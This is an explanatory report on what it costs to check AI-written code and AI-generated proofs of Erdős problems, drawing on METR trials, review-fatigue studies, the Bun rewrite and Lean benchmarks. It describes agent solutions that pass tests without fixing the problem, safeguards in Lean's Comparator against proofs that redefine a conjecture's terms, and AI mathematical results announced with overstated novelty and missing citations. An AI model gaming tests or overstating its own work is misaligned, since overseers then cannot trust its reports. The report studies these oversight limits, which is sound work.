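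Developers say they review AI-written code more strictly. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61% of 239 practitioners said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained, 44% would block it, compared with 19% for a human-written one. However, they may not be this strict in practice if their workload doubles. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on developers' online discussions, explains that reviewing AI-written code is tiring because the code is often clean and polished whether or not it is right, so reviewers can no longer rely on untidiness as a sign of a careless author.

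### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

Most coding benchmarks rely on automatic tests, which are much cheaper than human reviewers. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) measured how far the tests' results differ from reviewers' judgments. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, took agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from 500 real software issues. Four maintainers of the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 of these solutions without being told who or what had written them. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

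The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%, so a rejection is partly a matter of taste or chance. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, and the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

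The tests' errors were almost entirely in passing solutions that maintainers wouldn't accept. When maintainers looked at solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found a valid solution for only one issue. Some of the solutions that passed had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. A team that judged an agent by its test results would count about twice as many usable changes as these maintainers did, although a change with poor style may take only a few minutes to fix.

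METR stresses that this isn't a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the change after the first review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only the best models of their time.

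### Why detection rates change

Lijo's model of checking assumes that a given number of minutes always has the same chance of exposing an error, but real readers also respond to how often they find something. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment, published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

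People miss rare targets partly because of a shift in their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pool earlier experiments to study this shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

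If code reviewers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent improves, though fewer errors will get through in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, searchers would miss 35 targets when half the images contain one and 3 when 1% do, so misses become only about 12 times rarer when targets become 50 times rarer. At the same rates, a team that measured its reviewers on a poor agent's work and assumed they would still miss 7% of errors would expect fewer than one missed error per 1,000 outputs from the better agent, when the true number was three.

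*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect, and that it is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to reduce it, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms. A team could imitate this method by planting known defects in some of the changes it sends to reviewers and telling them afterwards what they missed.

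No published experiment seems to have varied how common defects are in code and measured how many of them reviewers miss. Reading code is also quite different from scanning an X-ray, because a reviewer can look straight at a defect without understanding that it is one.

The closest field evidence is a study of habit, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share ending in approval rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

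Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But careful reviewers would also comment less when they approved more, since good changes need fewer comments than bad ones. The agents were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether their code improved, so better code could also explain the approvals. Approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts somewhat against better code as the explanation. Testing whether the reviewers were missing more defects would require planting known ones.

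An experiment by Tufano and colleagues bears on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny. They gave some developers a ChatGPT review to start from, which identified 42% of the planted issues on average. These developers kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it had pointed to, and found a median of 50% of the issues, the same as those who worked alone. They also took longer, 56 minutes on average against 42, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people do their own review before looking at the AI's.

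That experiment concerns trust in an AI reviewer. Singh and colleagues studied trust in an AI author and found no clear effect of telling developers whether a person or an AI had proposed a revision. An older study of 37 students, which Rahman and colleagues also describe, found that the students accepted slightly fewer changes labelled as machine-written. So a label alone doesn't seem to make reviewers more trusting, but neither experiment tested how reviewers behave after months of mostly good work from the same agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue among the questions that need controlled studies.

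### The cost of catching a defect

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the 12 programs contained 48 planted issues, an average of four each. A reviewer who found half the issues in a program caught two in 42 minutes, or one every 21 minutes. Assuming a developer's time costs $100 an hour, that is roughly $70 per review and $35 per issue caught.

This estimate treats the median detection rate as the average and ignores anything else the reviewers found. It also gives a misleading comment the same weight as a wrong calculation. If we count only the 14 issues that made the programs do the wrong thing, and assume reviewers caught half of those too, the average review caught about 0.58 of them, at a cost of $120 each.

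Searching for longer would cost more per issue. If detection follows Lijo's curve, a second 42 minutes would expose half of the remaining issues, so developers would find one more instead of two, at a cost of $70. Better AI help could lower the cost. Tufano and colleagues gave a third group a complete and correct list of the planted issues, presented as an AI's review. Those developers usually reported every issue, but still took 57 minutes on average because they had to read and confirm each comment. That comes to about 14 minutes, or $24, per issue.

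The programs with planted defects had unusually many of them. Suppose instead that one change in ten contains a single functional defect, and that a review still takes 42 minutes, close to the rough figure for Google, and still catches half of the defects. A team would then need an average of 20 reviews to catch one defect, at a cost of $1,400. If the rarity of defects also made reviewers a quarter less likely to notice one, about the size of the drop in Wolfe's experiment, the cost would rise to about $1,870.

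Judged only by the defects they find, such reviews are worth doing only if an escaped defect costs over $1,400 more than fixing it during review. That is true of many bugs in a live payment system, but not of most bugs in an internal report. Teams also review code to keep it readable and to ensure that more than one person understands it, so $1,400 overstates the cost of finding a defect. A low cost per defect isn't a good target either, because the cheapest defects to find are in the worst code.

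## Do software developers gain once checking and repair are counted?

The time agents save on writing code could offset a lot of review, so review time alone doesn't settle whether they are worth using. A randomised trial gives a more direct answer. Researchers randomly assign developers' real tasks to allow or forbid AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take, including checking and repair.

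METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new work. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, splitting up anything longer than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

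Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The measured time covers the developer's own work on a task, including checking the AI's output and making changes a reviewer asked for. It leaves out the reviewer's time, so if AI-assisted code took longer to review, the full slowdown was larger than 19%.

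Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, as well as some time writing prompts. Applied to a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, these shares come to about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without either, the task would still have taken about 103 minutes. So faster review would have removed much of the slowdown but wouldn't have produced a gain. (This is a rough calculation, since the recordings cover only some of the tasks.)

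Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so much of their reviewing produced no code they could use. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

The developers didn't have to use AI, so anyone who knew when it would help could have avoided losing time. Becker and colleagues think the developers used it too often because they were over-optimistic. Lijo's model describes the same over-trust, but these developers kept checking the AI's work, and 75% said they read every line it wrote. The main harm from their misplaced trust was lost time.

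The result applies to developers who know their code very well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before and was more useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks, small scripts that run when someone saves a change, thought AI had saved three hours. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which a measure of time doesn't capture, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

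### Typical tasks and total hours

The 19% is the typical proportional change in the time a task takes. A manager would probably care more about the total number of extra hours, which can rise even when the typical change is zero. For example, if AI halves the time spent on a one-hour task and doubles the time spent on a four-hour one, the typical change is zero, but the total rises from 5 hours to 8.5.

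Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and found that total hours rose by 24% with AI. Times varied more with AI than without it, and the tasks that ran far over added more hours than the quick ones saved. AI doesn't seem to have slowed long tasks more than short ones. A raw comparison of average times gives 34%, a figure that Becker and colleagues also reported, but the AI group had slightly longer tasks by chance.

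None of these figures is precise, because the trial had only 16 developers. A method designed for small samples gives an interval for the 19% estimate that just includes zero. Lijo calculates that a trial of this size can reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks.

The trial also can't show how often AI helped, because developers did each task only once, with AI or without it. Suppose that three tasks take 60, 90 and 120 minutes by hand, and that a similar group of tasks takes 70, 100 and 130 minutes with AI. At least two explanations fit:

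| | By hand | With AI, if it slows every task | With AI, if it helps on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Task B | 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Task C | 120 minutes | 130 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total | 270 minutes | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |

Both explanations produce the same list of times with AI and the same average slowdown. Lijo applied this reasoning to METR's data and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

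The difference matters to anyone who can choose when to use AI. If AI slows every task, the developer should never use it. If it helps on tasks B and C, a developer who can recognise them in advance and uses AI only on those finishes all three tasks in 230 minutes, 40 fewer than by hand. METR's developers had that choice and used AI on about 84% of the recorded tasks where they could, so if AI helped on many tasks, they weren't good at picking them out.

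### The tasks that developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
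|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates favour AI, but both intervals include zero. Lijo estimates that total hours fell by 25% for the returning developers.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because of which developers and tasks are missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

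Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, working without AI looks faster than it was. A developer who runs several agents at once, or does something else while an agent works, can't easily say how much time any one task took.

METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates. Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can greatly reduce the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has 95 tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 5% less with AI, and five that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. Over all 100 tasks, AI cuts the total from 290 hours to 190.5, a saving of 34%, and the five large tasks account for 90 of the 99.5 hours saved. If the developer withholds those five, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

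Including them would only partly solve the problem. METR's usual method, which averages proportional changes, would give a saving of about 15% across all 100 tasks. That describes a typical task fairly well, but the 34% figure determines how much the developer's total working time changes over the year.

The size of the missing gains is less clear. The developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so "20 hours by hand" may be a poor guess too. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of larger gains among the tasks that developers did submit. The time saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developers' forecasts may therefore be somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because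 it gave a larger difference, and didn't calculate how uncertain the estimates were.

The largest saving TFD estimated for any one developer was 25%. TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the data. The estimate is reasonable if the missing tasks do resemble those, but it would be far too low if AI cut many of them from 20 hours to 2, because the averages for the submitted tasks include no saving that large.

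Records of everyday work can include developers who would refuse to give up AI for a study. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how many hours of work each day's output represented for 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex project. The share of working days with at least 24 hours' worth of output rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 12 hours' worth rose from 7% to 25%. The upper tail seems to be growing, but Epoch AI has no comparison with engineers working without AI and doesn't treat the rise as proof that AI caused it. The contributors are also building a coding agent, so they probably use one more skilfully than most developers.

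### Saving time on work of little value

Hours saved can overstate the value AI adds. If a developer would have done a 20-hour task by hand, finishing it in 2 hours frees 18 for other work. But if the task was worth only 5 hours of the developer's time, nobody would have done it by hand, and finishing it in 2 hours gains only 3. If each of the five large tasks in the example above were worth 5 hours, AI would add 15 hours of value on them instead of 90. Those 15 hours are still more than it saves on the other 95 tasks together.

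METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that now take little effort but aren't very important, such as making an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data.

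Even the lower figures may be too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who found AI useful may have been more willing to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains of any group.

The largest claims need particular care because a few of them can dominate an average. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could find public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In one other case, agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value.

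Later in 2026, METR ran a trial in which participants could not withhold tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, and they were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. The trial compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. However, a program's running time is unusually easy to check, and a single task can't show how gains vary across tasks.

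A better model made much less difference to whether projects accepted developers' work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied an interruption in access to Fable 5, which was suspended after three days and restored in July. In those first three days, 82% of pull requests from Fable 5 users named the model. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and most named Opus 4.8. Using Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that were merged by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

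The two results are compatible because the merge rate leaves out how long the developer and the reviewer took. Fable 5 could have helped people reach a good result hours sooner without changing that rate. The merge rate is also a weak test of quality, because about 70% of the pull requests were in the developers' own projects, where they can often approve their own work.

### From more code to more finished work

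Company experiments usually measure how much developers produce. Becker and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which AI tools running on models weaker than GPT-4 increased pull requests by 26% and lines of code by 55%. Neither measure subtracts the time other developers spent on review. Both can also rise without any gain, because AI may write longer code for the same job, and a developer can split one change into several pull requests.

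Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked work further, until it reached users. Their records came from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered 718 firms up to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks that reached users rose only slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%.

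The researchers identify code review as the bottleneck. After a firm adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The researchers also used a model to predict how long each task would take, and found no sign that larger tasks explained the slower growth in the number finished.

Finished tasks are a better measure than pull requests for a firm deciding whether to pay for agents. A task counts only after its code has passed review and gone into use, so the measure reflects at least the repairs needed to get it that far. It also indirectly reflects reviewers' time, since reviewers work for the same firm and can't finish other tasks while they review an agent's code. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that would change this conclusion. The averages include engineers who never used the agents,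 so heavy users may have gained more than the firm as a whole.

The same loss between writing and finishing appears in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. A developer who had adopted every type of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, produced:

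| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The tools look dozens of times more useful when judged by lines of code than by extra releases. None of the rows subtracts reviewers' time, although slow reviews can delay a release.

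Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what came from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, meaning not at all easily. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of a stage is

Y = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where A is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort. Doubling A while H stays the same raises Y by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights give a ceiling of this kind. The ceiling rises only if people put in more effort or if AI takes over some of the later stages as well.

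This affects how much weight to give to figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. That condition is demanding, because lines of code grew much faster than releases on GitHub. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument.

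Outsiders can't easily check what happened inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Counting releases gives a hit the same weight as a failure, so it could still miss the value of a few big successes. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at total use of new apps in four online stores, measured by ratings or downloads. A few large successes would raise that total even if most new apps failed. The number of new apps grew in most of the stores, but total use in the first three months after launch did not, and a larger share of new apps found almost no users. This is the best evidence here against large wins that a count of releases would miss. But apps can take longer than three months to catch on, and the stores don't include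 the software that companies write for themselves.

### Rework and maintenance

Developers spend more time later fixing errors that reviewers catch. In METR's first trial, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes on changes after review when they had used AI and 9.7 minutes when they hadn't, according to Lijo. The difference could be due to chance, since the interval runs from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more with AI. METR's 19% figure already includes this time, but a study that stops timing when the developer submits the code would leave it out.

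Defects noticed only after the merge are harder to count. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and He and colleagues counted reversed changes, which misses most defects.

Even correct code takes work to maintain, because somebody has to understand it before changing it. Chen and Stratton's figures suggest that lines of code rise by 30% and finished tasks by no more than 12%, which would mean at least 16% more code per finished task. METR's first trial found a similar pattern. Developers wrote 47% more code for tasks of the same forecast length when they could use AI, though this too could be due to chance.

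Some of the extra code is probably useful. In METR's second trial, developers said that how much documentation and how many tests they wrote could depend on whether they had AI. Tests add lines, but they make later changes easier to check. A firm can't tell from line counts whether the extra code helps or hurts, so it would have to compare how long later changes take in code written with and without agents.

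### A year's work in 11 days

The tasks in METR's trials were smaller than the largest jobs that agents now do. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job, which took the agents 11 days, would have taken a small team a full year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of the company's Fable 5 model.

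Sumner wanted to move Bun to Rust because many of its crashes came from memory-handling mistakes, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. For the remaining files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Within two minutes of starting, the agents were interfering with each other's unsaved work, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

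The finished change added more than a million lines of code, which no person could have read at that speed. Assuming an engineer reads 500 lines an hour, reading them all once would take more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. That alone would have used up much of the saving.

Instead, Sumner relied on several cheaper checks:

- The Rust compiler rejected code that broke its rules.
- Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change without the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
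- Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate comparisons between what the program does and what it should do, ran on the new version.
- Sumner read samples of the agents' output and, when he found a problem, changed the process that had caused it instead of correcting the code by hand.

The AI reviewers found real bugs that the compiler had missed, including one that would have released the same memory twice. But the same model wrote and reviewed the code, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes. The tests didn't have that weakness because they existed before the translation. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions.

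Automatic tests also suit translation better than most programming. The old program defines what the new one should do, and Sumner wanted the new code to resemble the old line by line. So the tests covered much more of what made the code acceptable than the SWE-bench tests did. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed.

Sumner also reported that Claude Code had run on the new version since June 17, that it started 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any public release, which supports the claim that the new version was in use. A month of use by many people with few noticed problems would probably expose common bugs but could easily miss rare ones.

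One success of this size can outweigh many small losses. The 246 tasks in METR's first trial took about 490 hours in total, or about two hours each. If the translation saved one engineer-year, or 2,000 hours, it would offset a 24% slowdown on more than 4,000 two-hour tasks.

But Sumner writes that spending a year without visible improvements for users was never a realistic option, and that his team had planned to prevent memory errors through stricter coding rules. The gain is therefore the value of a more reliable Bun compared with that plan, less the cost of the agents and of supervising them. This could be worth more or less than the 2,000 hours, so it can't be calculated by counting saved labour.

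Bun is also a poor guide to how often such translations succeed, since a failed one would probably not have been written about publicly. Sumner didn't expect it to work and limited the risk by giving the idea a week. Within days, a high share of the tests were passing. If success is worth 2,000 hours of an engineer's time and a failed trial takes 40, the trial is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 2%, before the cost of computing. It would be a worse bet for a project without such thorough tests, because the developers would have to write them first or pay someone to read a million lines of code.

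## What does each success on open mathematical problems cost?

An agent can write a proof in ordinary English, which an expert then has to read, or in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. Researchers have tried both on open problems from the same source, the collection that Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the 20th century, posed or popularised. Mathematics therefore allows a comparison that software rarely does, between checking that takes a lot of expert time and checking that takes little. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks which are still open.

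### 13 useful answers from 700 problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent on 700 problems that the website listed as open. The agent, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, writes proofs in English, looks for errors in them and revises them. An AI check first narrowed down the answers, and human experts then graded the ones that passed:

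| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate answers left after the AI check | 212 |
| Answers that experts could grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

The AI check passed more than two flawed answers for every correct one, as the earlier base-rate calculation predicts when few of the answers checked are correct.

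Only five of the 13 useful answers seem to be new. The other eight problems already had solutions in the literature, although the website still listed them as open. Feng and colleagues originally counted six new solutions, but a week after first posting the paper, they reclassified the solution to problem 935 as a rediscovery.

The experts spent longer searching the literature and working out what the problems meant than checking the proofs. A reader can reject a proof at its first fatal error, but a search for an earlier solution has no such stopping point. A solution may exist even if the search finds nothing, because it may use different terms or appear somewhere unexpected. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of problem 397, which AI solved in January 2026. The problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for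 the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source.

The meaning of a problem is hard to settle because a one-line statement can leave out a condition that Erdős took for granted. The literal question may then have an easy answer from which mathematicians learn nothing. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not answer the intended question. These are probably the most annoying outputs to check, because the logic is sound and the expert has to go back to the original source to see what went wrong.

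The cost of this expert checking is unknown, but the number of candidates allows a rough estimate. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour and the average candidate takes one hour to judge, checking all 212 costs $21,200, or $4,240 for each of the five new solutions. If the average were about 2.4 hours, including the literature search, human checking alone would cost about $10,000 per new solution.

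### 68 problems with a computer as the checker

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) removed most of that reading. For its benchmark, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. An AI model had to prove or disprove each one without human help in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

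In Lean, definitions, statements and proofs are all code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A second program, Comparator, guards against tricks. It takes a trusted copy of the conjecture and accepts a submission only if:

- the submission proves exactly the same statement
- every definition behind the statement is unchanged, so that nobody can make a conjecture true by redefining one of its terms
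- the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms
- the whole proof passes the kernel again from scratch.

A proof that passes is correct unless the kernel, Comparator or the sandbox that isolates it has a fault. Repeated attempts therefore don't carry the risk they do with checks that sometimes accept wrong proofs, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. At $300 an attempt, 68 attempts cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per success.

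The true figure for that run is slightly higher. The software calculated GPT-6 Astra's costs using an older model's prices, so the failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. With this larger budget, the model also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. Dividing the run's total cost by all three successes gives a little over $12,000 per success.

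Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. These raised the number of resolved conjectures to five and the total cost to more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per resolved conjecture. One of the five was Erdős's problem 1, which he posed in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and GPT-6 Astra disproved this.

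The successes were very unevenly spread:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | – |

A user pays $10,000 per success because nobody can tell in advance which problems are cheap to solve. That figure isn't the price of any particular problem. Problem 74 cost $159 on average, while the price of most of the others is unknown and may be far beyond any sensible budget. All 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total, and almost all the rest was spent on failures.

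### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can't check whether a formal statement correctly translates the original question. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), stresses that a translation can compile, and even have a valid proof, while changing the meaning of its source. In FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library of formalised problems, and Bloom chose among the versions when there were several. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

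This work has to be done only once per problem, however many models attempt it and however often they fail. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast their benchmark with First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees graded 39 AI-written submissions in English, with two or three referees for each. The organisers of First Proof would have to repeat that effort for every new system, but referees can assess whether a proof is clearly written, cites earlier work accurately and needs small or large revisions, which Lean can't do.

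A careless choice of statements can bring back the ambiguity that took up so much of Feng's experts' time. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search*, from May 2026, reported that an agent working in Lean had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. All nine proofs were correct, but according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from only seven problems, and just four of those were unambiguously resolved. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set, which has several meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, and it is still open for a third.

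Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by Astra, all with Lean proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them. OpenAI had to correct its claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The proofs still hold, but Astra contributed less to them than the announcement implied.

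People also have to judge how valuable a result is and explain its proof, and the $10,000 does not include the time this takes. Bloom, who has criticised the use of his whole website as a measure of AI progress, points out that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and were solved by small changes to well-known methods. Feng and colleagues similarly think their own 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Someone still has to work out what ideas each proof contains. Bloom wrote informal explanations of the five solutions himself, and found a more natural way to understand the disproof of problem 1.

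Formal proof shifts some of the work of checking to the agent, which has to write every step in a form the computer accepts. If an argument relies on a standard theorem that Lean's library lacks, the agent has to prove that theorem too, which may cost more than the new argument. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability. An agent that used up its $300 budget may have had a correct proof in English, but an expert would have had to read it, along with the wrong proofs of other conjectures, to find out.

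### Comparing the cost of a success

The projects line up as follows, if "a few hundred dollars" means $300 for each attempt:

| Project | Problems attempted | Successes | Computing cost per success | Main human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 | 5 new, 8 already solved | Unknown | Judging 212 candidate answers |
| *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* | 353 | 9 statements | About $12,000 | Deciding what the proofs settled |
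| Adamczewski and Bloom, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | About $10,000 | Choosing and reviewing 68 statements |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, all attempts | 68 | 5 | Over $44,000 | The same 68 statements |

If only the four unambiguous resolutions count, the second row rises to about $26,000. The human work has no price in any row.

The table doesn't show which method is cheaper. Feng's agent may have cost very little to run, and if experts needed only an hour to check each candidate, each new solution would have cost $4,240 plus computing, less than half the price in FrontierMath Erdős. But Bloom left out the kind of obscure problem that Feng's agent solved, and the two projects used models from different times, so the difference in price reflects the problems and the models as well as the method of checking.

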